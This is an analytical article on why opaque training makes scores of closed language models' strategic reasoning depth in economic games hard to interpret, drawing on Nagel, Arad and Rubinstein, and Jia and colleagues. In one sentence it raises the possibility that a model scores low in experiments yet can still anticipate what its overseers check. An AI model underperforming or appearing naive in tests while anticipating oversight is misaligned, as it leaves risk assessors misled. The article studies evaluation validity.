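# Unknown training as a confound in measuring the strategic reasoning of commercial language models

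## What is measured and what outsiders cannot see

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by working out what other players will do and how best to respond. Experimental economists have long studied it by having people play small games for money, and researchers now give the same games to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They use the moves to infer depth of reasoning, which is the number of steps of "what I do, given what they do, given what they think I do" behind a choice. This inference is uncertain even for people. It is weaker still for closed models, which are commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an app or a programming interface, because nobody outside the company knows in any detail which texts and rewards shaped them. If the training text included the game and its solution, the model may repeat the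 solution without working anything out. Unknown training is then a confound, an unmeasured cause that produces the same observation as the reasoning researchers want to measure.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Game theorists write a simple game as a table of payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each cell gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

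| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| You defect | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about the other player. If you think the other player will cooperate with probability *q*, your expected payoff is 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, from cooperating and 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 4*q*, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, so it is the best response to every possible belief. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

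This game is a poor measure of reasoning depth. Players defect whether they have thought hard about the opponent or only compared the two rows of the table. Cooperation is also hard to interpret, because the player may have misunderstood the table or may understand it and care what the other person gets. To tell one step of reasoning from two, an experimenter needs a game whose best move depends on how many steps the other player has reasoned.

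### The beauty contest

The best-known game of that kind is the beauty contest, named after a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers tried to pick the face that other readers would prefer. In the laboratory version, every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67, and nobody has a reason to name a higher number. If everyone sees that, nobody has a reason to go above 44. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

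In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) proposed a simpler account of how people choose their numbers. A player who ignores the others picks at random or picks the midpoint, 50. A player who expects the others to do this picks two-thirds of 50, about 33. The reply to 33 is 22, the reply to 22 is about 15, and after *n* steps the number is 50 × (2/3)^*n*, which approaches 0 without reaching it. Economists now call the general scheme the level-k model, in which a level-0 player does not reason strategically and a level-k player best-responds to level k − 1.

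In Nagel's sessions where the target was two-thirds of the average guess, 67 people played in four groups for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Close to half of the guesses were near 33 or 22, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. The best guess given the others' choices was about 25, so a player who had correctly derived the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost in all four groups. A guess of 0 is evidence that a player knows the equilibrium, but not that they can anticipate what other players will do.

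The later rounds also show that guesses can move towards equilibrium without deeper reasoning. The same groups played four times and saw the results after each round. By the fourth round, the median guess had dropped to 10 or below in every group, and a guess of 10 is four steps deep when counted from 50. But when Nagel counted from the previous round's average, the most common depth was still two, and she rejected the idea that people had come to reason in more steps. Seeing how others had played had given them a lower starting point.

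### The 11–20 money request game

A player in the beauty contest can also reach a low number without level-k reasoning, by eliminating dominated numbers or simply naming the equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game that leaves less room for these alternatives. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The natural starting point is 20, the largest guaranteed amount. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and each further step costs one guaranteed shekel, so the depth of a choice is 20 minus the request.

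No pair of fixed requests is in equilibrium, since one player can always gain by undercutting or by going back up to 20. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities. Every request *x* that players use must pay as much on average as a safe 20, so *x* + 20 × P(*x* + 1) = 20, where P is the probability of facing that request. This gives 5 per cent for 20, 10 for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, and the remaining 25 falls on 15. The 108 economics students who played at Tel Aviv University, none of whom had studied game theory, did something else:

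| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Nearly three-quarters asked for 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to three, two and one steps of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein then asked the students to explain their choices in writing. Most of those in the 17–19 range described exactly the chain of replies that the model assumes. Students who asked for lower amounts often called their choice a guess, and no student who asked for less than 16 described the five or more steps that the number implies. Scoring by the number alone would count a request for 13 as seven steps of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein note of earlier studies in general that an experimenter may assign a choice to some level of reasoning when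 a completely different decision rule produced it.

In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found the same shallow pattern, but players under time pressure came closer to the equilibrium, "perhaps coincidentally". Experimenters can at least ask human subjects to explain their choices, and they know roughly what those subjects have studied.

### How a company makes a model, and what it reveals about each stage

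*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence of training, though companies vary it and keep adding to it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. Preference training then pushes it towards answers that people prefer. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the compared answers directly, without the second model. More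 recently, companies have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct, for example when it gets a sum right or writes code that passes its tests.

The fullest survey of what companies disclose about their models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group based mainly at Stanford and Princeton has compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, scored 13 companies by how many of 100 pieces of information each adequately disclosed. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that drop may come from changes to the indicators, many of which were new or stricter. The scores apply to the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have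 since replaced.

Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, met none of the five indicators on the properties of their pretraining data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate the model. Researchers would want to know about such overlap before giving a model a game from a published paper.

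Demonstrations for SFT come from hired writers, from users or from other models. The index has 12 indicators on how companies acquire data, including their main sources of new human writing and the instructions they give the writers. OpenAI met one of the 12, Anthropic three and Google four. A model trained on another model's outputs can also inherit that model's habits. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, disclosed nothing about such dependencies.

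Companies disclose more about the aims of preference training, and many publish documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. An experimenter might guess from these values that the model will lean towards cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but could not predict whether it will cooperate in 55 per cent of games or in 95, because the list does not include the comparisons the raters made or show how strongly training enforced any of the values.

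When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, an outsider would want to see the list of training problems. A game with a single equilibrium is a convenient problem to include because a program can check the answer. Seven of the 13 companies told Wan and colleagues or the public which capabilities they had optimized for in post-training, and roughly half described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. A category such as "mathematics" or "reasoning" does not show whether the beauty contest was among the problems.

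Outsiders who can download a model's weights may still not know how it was trained. Alibaba and DeepSeek release their weights, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives them 26 and 32 points respectively. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for its data.

### What the law requires

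Wan and colleagues suggest that companies don't disclose their training data because of competition and because copyright lawsuits make it risky to name sources. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California in December 2025 over a disclosure law. It called its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

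California's AB 2013, in section 3111 of the Civil Code, requires a developer to post documentation about its training data before it offers a generative system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. According to the National Law Review, the statute counts "testing, validating, or fine tuning" as training, so the requirement also covers post-training. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI, which appealed. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the requirement remains in force.

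The statute requires only a high-level summary on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic data. It does not require a list of individual works. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An experimenter can learn from this that the corpus included public material, but not whether it included Arad and Rubinstein's table of results.

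The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must list their main datasets and the web domains from which they scraped the most content. This is more detailed than the disclosure California requires, and a domain that hosts economics papers might appear in the list. But the list would not show which papers the provider kept after filtering, or how many copies of them it used in training.

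### What an experimenter can observe

An outside researcher sends text to a closed model and receives text back. The model generates its answer one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a request for 17 shekels on one run and 18 on the next. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which shows how close the alternatives were. Otherwise, the researcher has to repeat the prompt many times and count the answers. With a hundred repetitions, the estimate of a share near one half has a standard error of five percentage points. The repetitions also all come from a single model, so they are a poor match for Arad and Rubinstein's 108 different students.

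Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some providers show that text, some show a summary, and some hide it. A summary resembles the students' written explanations in form, but the researcher usually cannot compare it with the original text.

Hidden instructions add to the uncertainty. In an app, the company usually places a system prompt, a block of text that sets the model's role, tone and limits, before the user's message. Under the transparency index, companies are asked to disclose the default system prompt for only one of their channels. Two researchers who test the same model, one through the app and the other through the programming interface, may therefore be testing it under different instructions. An instruction to be considerate could plausibly change the model's move in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

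A provider may also change the model without changing the product name, by retraining it or by serving it at a lower numerical precision to save money. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but each company decides what to include, and six of the companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. If a model's request is 17 in March and 19 in June, the difference may come from the new wording in the June prompt or from a change in the model.

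### One move, several histories

Suppose a closed model plays the 11–20 game and asks for 17. It may have reasoned through three replies, from 20 to 19 to 18 to 17. It may have repeated published results from its pretraining text, where 17 is the most common choice. Preference training may have taught it to avoid answers that look greedy or extreme, and so to avoid both ends of the range. Or it may have solved so many exercises with a marked answer that it treats any game as a problem with a known solution and produces a number from the equilibrium set. A request for 20, which counts as zero steps of reasoning, is just as ambiguous, since a model could work through every step and still prefer the guaranteed amount. By Bayes' rule, a move shifts the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to that move. If reasoning and recall both make 17 likely, the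 ratio is close to one, and seeing 17 gives the researcher almost no evidence for either one. A thousand more games with the same wording do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of a number that both explanations predict.

Unknown training matters most when people rely on a model outside the game in which it was tested. Plaat and colleagues list large-scale social science simulations among the new uses of language models. If a simulated population reproduces Nagel's averages because her results were in the model's training text, the match is little evidence of how that population would answer a question nobody has yet put to real people. A company that uses a model to negotiate has a similar problem, because counterparties will not keep to textbook payoffs and a trained habit of agreeableness could cost the company money on every contract. For people who judge risk, a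 misleadingly low score may be the more dangerous error. A model that plays naively in an experiment because training made it cooperative or cautious may still be able to anticipate what its overseers will check.

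## How choices in games become a depth score

In the 11–20 game, an experimenter can subtract a player's request from 20 to get the number of reasoning steps behind it. Most games have no such scale. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a model answers "row 0" or "row 1", and either answer could come from almost any depth of reasoning. Researchers therefore give the model the same game many times, count how often it picks each action, and find the depth that makes those counts most probable. The score depends on their assumptions about how a player turns payoffs into choices.

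*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to more models than most studies. Its abstract describes a method that separates "intrinsic reasoning from contextual influence". The paper used the truncated quantal response model, which economists developed for human players who reason to different depths and sometimes make mistakes.

### From thirty answers to one number

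For each game, Jia and colleagues sent a model the same prompt in 30 independent trials. The prompt showed the payoffs as a matrix and contained instructions to maximise the number the model would get and to reply with only the row number, without any thinking process. The data for a game are the counts *c*_j, the number of times the model picked each action *j*.

The statistical model assumes that a player's level *k* varies from trial to trial and follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ (tau):

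*f*_k = τ^*k* e^(−τ) / *k*!

The depth score is τ. At τ = 1, 37 per cent of choices come from level 0, 37 per cent from level 1, 18 per cent from level 2 and the rest from higher levels. A level-0 player picks each action with equal probability. A level-k player expects a mixture of all lower levels, in the proportions *f*_0 to *f*_(k−1), rather than only the level just below, as in the level-k model described earlier. The player uses that belief to calculate the expected payoff *U*_j of each action.

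The player does not always take the best action. It chooses by a logit rule, which gives better-paid actions a higher probability:

*p*_j(*k*) = exp(λ_k *U*_j) / Σ_a exp(λ_k *U*_a), with λ_k = γ*k*

The precision λ_k determines how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At zero the player picks at random, and at high values it almost always picks the best-paid action. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast precision rises with each level. The predicted share of action *j* is the average over levels:

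*p*_j = Σ_k *f*_k *p*_j(*k*)

A computer then searches for the τ and γ that maximise Σ_j *c*_j ln *p*_j, which is, up to an additive constant, the logarithm of the probability of the observed counts. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood.

In the study's baseline Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, the expected payoff from defecting is 1 + *q* higher than from cooperating, as in the version with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1 above. When γ is large, players at every level above zero defect and level-0 players defect half the time, so the predicted share of cooperation is e^(−τ)/2. Solving for τ gives the fitted value, −ln(2 × share of cooperation). A model that cooperates in 13 of 30 trials scores −ln(26/30), or 0.143.

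### One model, very different depths

Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on 13 games. Six were smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Newer models have since replaced all the closed models in the study, so the scores describe the systems of late 2024 and early 2025. The table gives τ for five of the models in six of the games.

| Model | Competitive | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt, high payoff | Prisoner's Dilemma | Sequential | Bayesian (50%) |
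|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.741 | 2.800 | 0.628 | 0.143 | 2.846 | 4.225 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.309 | 3.550 | 4.226 | 3.352 | 0.635 | 4.225 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.075 | 3.550 | 4.226 | 2.718 | 0.516 | 4.225 |
| GPT-4o | 1.543 | 0.602 | 0.143 | 1.665 | 0.222 | 1.973 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.131 | 3.390 | 1.322 | 1.333 | 0.717 | 2.014 |

GPT-o1 has the highest score of any model in the baseline competitive game and one of the lowest in the baseline Prisoner's Dilemma, a 33-fold difference. An earlier version of the paper reports the same two scores. People's depth also varies between games, but a difference this large makes it hard to treat τ as a property of the model.

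Jia and colleagues attribute the differences to styles of reasoning. They read the reasoning text or summaries of three leading models and found that GPT-o1 relied on maximin, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. They argue that this works well against an adversary but is too cautious elsewhere. The explanation fits both Stag Hunt scores. In that game, each player gets 8 if both cooperate, a lone cooperator gets 0, and the safe action gives 7 or 5. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns 4 on average and playing safe earns 6, so the estimator counts the safe action as the deep one. In the high-payoff version, joint cooperation gives 20, and the estimator counts cooperation as deep. A maximin player chooses the safe action in both versions, so it scores high in the first and low in the second.

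Maximin does not explain GPT-o1's τ of 0.143 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which must have another cause. The worst outcome of cooperating is 0 and the worst outcome of defecting is 1, so a maximin player always defects, which should give it a very high τ. Maximin also involves no belief about how the other player thinks. If GPT-o1 used it in the competitive game too, as the excerpts suggest, it got the highest depth score there without reasoning about its opponent's reasoning.

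The paper's account of DeepSeek-R1 has a similar problem. Under the paper's formulas, a player can earn a high, well-fitting score in the Prisoner's Dilemma only by defecting, and a τ of 2.718 corresponds to defecting about 97 per cent of the time. Yet Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 does well in such games because reinforcement learning optimised it for "social interaction and mutual benefit".

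The Stag Hunt also shows that the estimator can give a low score to a language model with a correct belief. If the language model expects its partner to cooperate, and so always cooperates in the baseline version, it is playing a best response and its side of a Nash equilibrium. It scores near zero because in the statistical model every opponent is a mixture of random players and players who respond to random players.

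### The score for giving the same answer every time

The value 4.225, or 4.226, appears 11 times in the main results table, for five different models. It is very likely a product of the software. If a model gives the answer favoured by every level above zero in all 30 trials, the formula fits better and better as τ grows, and no finite value is best. A program cannot add up infinitely many levels, though, so it stops at some level *K*. Unless it rescales the remaining weights, raising τ eventually pushes probability past the cut-off, where it is lost. The fit is then best at

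τ = (*K*!/2)^(1/*K*)

which is 4.225 for *K* = 10. Jia and colleagues say only that they cut the sum at a sufficiently large level, but the match to three decimals makes 10 the likely value. The best fit in their table of likelihoods, −0.023, is also what this calculation gives for two players who never vary their answer. With a cut-off at level 20, the same answers would have scored about 8.0.

Nine of the 11 ceiling scores come from the two Bayesian games, in which players do not know which of two payoff matrices applies. In both matrices, row 0 gives a higher payoff than row 1 whatever the other player does, so a model can answer perfectly without forming a belief about the opponent or using the stated probabilities. Every game in which different depths of reasoning lead to the same action has this weakness.

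### A cooperative player who looks shallow

The formulas assume that a player wants only its own payoff. A player might instead add θ (theta) times the other player's payoff to its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 + 4θ and defecting is worth 6 + θ, so cooperating is better when θ is above 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 1 + 6θ and defecting is worth 2 + 2θ, so cooperating is better when θ is above 1/4. When θ is above 2/3, the player therefore cooperates whatever it expects the other to do, so it could predict the other's move through ten layers of reasoning and still cooperate in all 30 trials.

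An estimator that assumes θ = 0 cannot describe this player. Defecting always has the higher payoff in its formulas, so the predicted share of cooperation never exceeds one half. Its best fit to 30 cooperative choices out of 30 is therefore one half, which it can reach by setting either τ or γ to zero, whatever the value of the other. The program then reports a depth of zero if it set τ to zero, or an arbitrary depth that depends on where its search began if it set γ to zero.

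Fitting the same 30 choices with θ = 1 assumes that the player values both payoffs equally. Joint cooperation is then worth 8 to the player, an outcome where only one player cooperates is worth 7, and joint defection is worth 4. Cooperating is better against every possible opponent, so every level above zero cooperates, and the score is 4.225, the maximum when the cut-off is level 10. Under the earlier assumption about preferences, the same choices scored zero or an arbitrary number.

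Between 1/4 and 2/3, the player prefers to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, so its choice depends on what it expects the other player to do. The standard estimator also fails to account for this, because it counts every cooperative move as a sign of shallow reasoning or noise.

Jia and colleagues reduced the problem by telling models to maximise their own number. If a model follows that instruction completely, θ is zero. But preference training can leave a model with a tendency to cooperate, and an outsider cannot assume that one line in a prompt removes it. GPT-o1's value of 0.143 would fit a model that defected in 17 of 30 trials because this tendency conflicted with the instruction, but it would fit a model choosing at random equally well.

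### A remembered answer that looks deep

The opposite error is easier to produce. Suppose a model was trained on many texts that give mutual defection as the solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma. It recognises the game and defects in all 30 trials, without comparing the payoffs or considering the other player. The estimator assigns it a score of 4.225, the same as a model that only compares the two rows or one that carefully works out what the other player expects.

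### Why γ does not control for training

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), called the structure of the game a confounder and said that accounting for γ "isolates strategic depth from external factors". The more careful NeurIPS version describes γ as the consistency of choices given payoffs and beliefs, and says that γ "does not encode preferences over outcomes".

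Researchers usually need to measure a confounder or hold it fixed to control for it, and they cannot do either with a closed model's training. The estimator gets γ from the same 30 answers as τ, and researchers cannot tell from those answers which games the model read about or which choices were rewarded in training. γ also cannot absorb the effect of training indirectly, because it multiplies the payoffs that the experimenter wrote down. It can strengthen or weaken a preference for the action with the higher payoff but cannot reverse it. Training can also give the model a cooperative preference, which changes the payoffs themselves, or lead it to recall an answer, in which case it may not use the payoffs at all.

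The two parameters are also hard to tell apart. In a symmetric game with two actions, both τ and γ have to be estimated from one number, the share of defections. A share of 57 per cent gives τ = 0.143 if γ is large, but the formulas predict almost the same share when τ = 3 and γ is about 0.06. The first result describes a player that mostly chooses at random but picks the best response whenever it reasons, and the second describes a player that thinks three steps ahead on average but whose reasoning barely affects its choices. More generally, when γ is small, the choices depend almost entirely on the product γτ.

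When γ is zero, τ has no effect on the predictions. The paper reports a γ of 0.000 and a fit no better than chance for GLM-4, a small open model, in 12 of the 13 games. The main table still lists depths for it in those games, from 0.173 to 1.488. These depths are not evidence of strategic reasoning, because any other number would have fitted equally well. The depth scores should be read together with the values of γ and the quality of fit, which Jia and colleagues publish in an appendix.

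Jia and colleagues think training probably influences τ. When they asked models to imagine a person with certain traits before playing, some scores shifted. For instance, GPT-4o's τ was 0.27 higher on average when the person was a woman. They attribute such shifts to associations in the training text, possibly modified by RLHF. The evidence is fairly weak, because they tested 22 traits per model and found two effects for GPT-4o that were significant at the 5 per cent level, when about one could be expected by chance. But if their explanation is right, τ includes the effects of training. The earlier version of the paper lists post-training among the factors whose influence on reasoning is still unclear.

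### The same weights at two depths

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) raised the measured depth of GPT-4 without further training. One of their games was a ten-round beauty contest with five players and a target of 80 per cent of the average. In the simplest condition, they described the game and asked the model for a number. In their method, a program first asks the model what each opponent would choose. It then puts those predictions into a new prompt and asks for the best reply. The program can repeat this inside each prediction by asking what the opponent thinks the others will choose. The experimenter sets the number of layers, *K*.

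With *K* = 2, a GPT-4 player won an average of 65 per cent of rounds across opponents that used various prompting methods, compared with 16 per cent with the plain prompt. Zhang and colleagues also scored the model's depth on a scale based on human experiments, including Nagel's. Its score rose from 0.25 to 1.89 at *K* = 3, close to the 1.91 of financial newspaper readers who had played a similar game.

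They conclude that the method establishes higher-order beliefs in the model. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that GPT-4 can answer each call sensibly when a program decides how many steps to take. At *K* = 1 a player does not anticipate anyone, so *K* = 3 means two layers of anticipation, and a score of 1.89 is close to the depth that the program imposed. For one move in a five-player game, the published algorithm makes 21 separate calls to the model: one for the final choice, four for the opponents and 16 for what the opponents expect.

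The scores of 0.25 and 1.89 each measure GPT-4 together with a particular prompt and procedure, so neither is the model's true depth. The comparison between models in Jia and colleagues' study also depends on prompt and procedure. Their prompt asked for only a row number, so GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had to answer at once. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason internally before they answer, and in the baseline competitive game they generated about 7,700, 8,900 and 11,000 tokens on average. Part of their lead may come from having had the chance to reason first.

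When Jia and colleagues asked the other models to reason step by step, some scores rose and others fell. In the baseline competitive game, Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.131 to 4.264 and GPT-4o fell from 1.543 to 0.511. In the baseline Stag Hunt, Claude 3 Opus fell from 3.390 to 0.270. The researchers treat such drops as failures of reasoning, but the Stag Hunt drop could also mean that Claude reasoned about its partner and chose to cooperate, which the estimator counts as shallow.

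According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), studies of strategic behaviour have typically used models without added reasoning methods or tools. The scores from these studies may therefore understate what the same models could do as agents. Reports of a depth score should always include the prompt and how much reasoning the model was allowed.

### The same choices under two models of levels

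*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models played four classic games and 11 randomly generated ones for 30 rounds each, and the paper fitted their choices in two ways. The first assumes that each player responds only to the level just below and makes errors at an estimated rate. The second assumes that players respond to a Poisson mixture of all lower levels, much as in Jia and colleagues' model, but without logit noise.

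Llama 3.1 70B ranked first of the six with a score of 1.13 in the first version and third with 0.75 in the second, although the choices were the same. The conditions of play also changed the scores. In the first version, GPT-4o's score fell from 1.10 to 0.60 when it could discuss the game with an adviser (another copy of the same model), and Llama's rose from 1.13 to 1.54 when it was shown the full history of earlier rounds.

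Liu and colleagues allowed four levels, from 0 to 3, so no model could score above 3. A 1.1 on their scale is not comparable to a 4.2 on Jia and colleagues' scale. Liu and colleagues found that a model's score stayed fairly stable against different opponents. This shows that the measure is consistent, but a habit or a remembered rule would produce equally stable scores.

They also argue that pretraining cannot have leaked the answers, because a name such as "Prisoner's Dilemma" covers a class of games, not one specific payoff table. This is unconvincing for the classic games, since "defect" is a rule for the whole class and a model can remember it as easily as a single answer. Leakage is less likely for the 11 random games.

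### What "intrinsic" can mean

Jia and colleagues wanted to measure intrinsic reasoning. In a person, that might mean natural ability, as opposed to what a course in game theory added. A language model starts as a set of random numbers and gets all its abilities from training, so if "intrinsic" meant "not due to training", every model would have an intrinsic depth of zero. It is more useful to distinguish training that taught the model a method for working out an answer from training that taught it the answer itself.

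*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) illustrates this contrast with two students preparing for a game theory exam. The bad student memorises that both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and doesn't know what to do when the exam changes the payoffs. The good student memorises what a Nash equilibrium is and can find one in a game they have never seen. Only the bad student's kind of memorising is a problem. Horton and colleagues think language models often resemble the good student.

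Horton and colleagues offer some evidence that models do more than repeat their sources. They point out that models invent facts and that models' answers differ from the human results even for published experiments. They also tested one result directly. In a well-known survey question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, and GPT-4 judged this more or less fair depending on the political views it was told to adopt. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and events, plus ten more meant to change the answers. They report that the effects held across dozens of such variations.

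Their argument is sound for their purpose of simulating people. If a simulated shopper reacts to prices as real shoppers do, it matters less whether the model reasoned or absorbed the pattern from text. Someone measuring depth of reasoning needs to know which it was. The tests with new wording also keep the structure of the question, because a bakery that raises its prices before a holiday is still a seller taking advantage of demand. A model could pass them with one remembered attitude. Detecting a model that relies on memory requires changing the game so that the remembered answer is wrong.

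The students suggest a definition that outsiders can test. A model has depth *k* in a class of games, with a stated prompt and reasoning allowance, if its choices respond to the payoffs as a depth-*k* player's would, across games it cannot have memorised. When a change in the payoffs changes such a player's best action, the model's choice must change in the same way. The ability counts whichever stage of training produced it, so a model that learned a depth-*k* method through reinforcement learning has depth *k* if the method works on new games.

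The definition also lets a researcher distinguish a preference from a habit. Suppose the lone defector's payoff rises from 6 to 9. If the cooperative player with θ = 1 expects the other to cooperate, it should now defect, because defecting is worth 10 to it and cooperating is still worth 8. A model with a fixed habit of cooperating would keep cooperating. By varying the payoffs over many games, a researcher can estimate θ alongside depth instead of assuming that θ is zero.

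The hardest condition to meet is that the model cannot have memorised the games, since nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training data. Using new payoffs may not be enough. In a game with two players and two actions each, a player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways if there are no ties. That gives only 576 combinations for the two players, and many of these are the same game with the rows, columns or players swapped. A model could have learned an answer for each type of game. With three actions each, there are about 130 billion combinations.

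## Games and their solutions in the pretraining text

The games that researchers use most are also the most likely to appear in a model's pretraining text. Textbooks, lecture notes, exam answers and research papers explain the Prisoner's Dilemma and the beauty contest, usually with the solution. Depending on what a model learned from this text, its depth score can be too high or too low.

### Solutions, results and theories

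A model can recall a game's solution, the choices people made in published experiments, or the theory that names and explains the game.

Recalling a game's solution usually makes a model appear to reason deeply. A model that has read that everyone should name 0 in the beauty contest can name 0 without reasoning. It then gets the highest possible score, because no finite number of steps on Nagel's scale reaches 0. The 11–20 game has no single answer to remember, since its equilibrium is a set of probabilities over requests. A model that remembered those probabilities and drew its requests from them would have an average depth of 3.25 steps, compared with 2.9 for Arad and Rubinstein's students.

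Recalling published results makes a model look human. It can copy the most common request, 17, which counts as three steps of reasoning. It can also use the results to predict its opponent's request. Against a player drawn from Arad and Rubinstein's table, a request for 17 earns 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels on average, while 16 earns 22.4 and 18 earns 20.4. A model that recalls the table and computes the best reply will therefore request 17, and the experimenter will record three steps of reasoning when the model took only one.

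The effect of remembering a theory is harder to predict. A model that recognises a level-k experiment can keep extending the chain from 20 to 19 to 18. If it applies the method correctly to new payoffs, its apparent depth of reasoning is real, like that of the good student in Horton and colleagues' example. But the same literature reports that people usually stop after two or three steps. A model may stop there too because it was trained on those reports, and its score then reflects that literature more than any limit or belief of its own.

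### Retrieval as a general explanation

Teo (2026) proposes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that retrieval explains most of the difference between models and people in canonical games. In Teo's account, a human choice is the classical solution plus a correction, δ, that arises because people cannot do the full calculation. A language model takes the solution from its training text, so its δ is about zero. In a new game it has to calculate, and its errors should then follow patterns in the training text. Teo accepts that reasoning models calculate when they play, but argues that computing budget and context length limit them, while memory and attention limit people.

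The paper is purely theoretical, and some of the evidence it collects does not fit its argument. It cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and people in 37 per cent. The classical solution, one of the most often printed, is never to cooperate, so a model that retrieved it would never have cooperated. The beauty contest is another counterexample. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 for a guess in a three-player contest with a target of two-thirds of the average. Both picked 50, which counts as no reasoning. A model may not use a solution even if it is almost certainly in the training text.

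Teo suggests checking for retrieval by presenting a game in at least five different wordings. Human deviations from the solution should stay stable across the wordings, while a model's retrieved output should vary. This test could easily mislead, because a model that has memorized "defect" as the answer to any Prisoner's Dilemma will give it in every wording, and a model that calculates the answer may make mistakes when the wording is awkward.

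### Eight models in the 11–20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 game because it was newer and less famous than the beauty contest, so models were less likely to have memorised it. Between February and April 2024, they gave the rules to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and four open-weight Llama models. Each model played 1,000 separate sessions and gave a reason with each request. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

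The more advanced models, except GPT-3.5, mostly asked for 20 or 19, which count as zero steps and one step of reasoning. GPT-3.5 used the whole range, and its requests varied more than the students'. No model's distribution matched the students'. This was surprising because several earlier studies of the beauty contest had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people.

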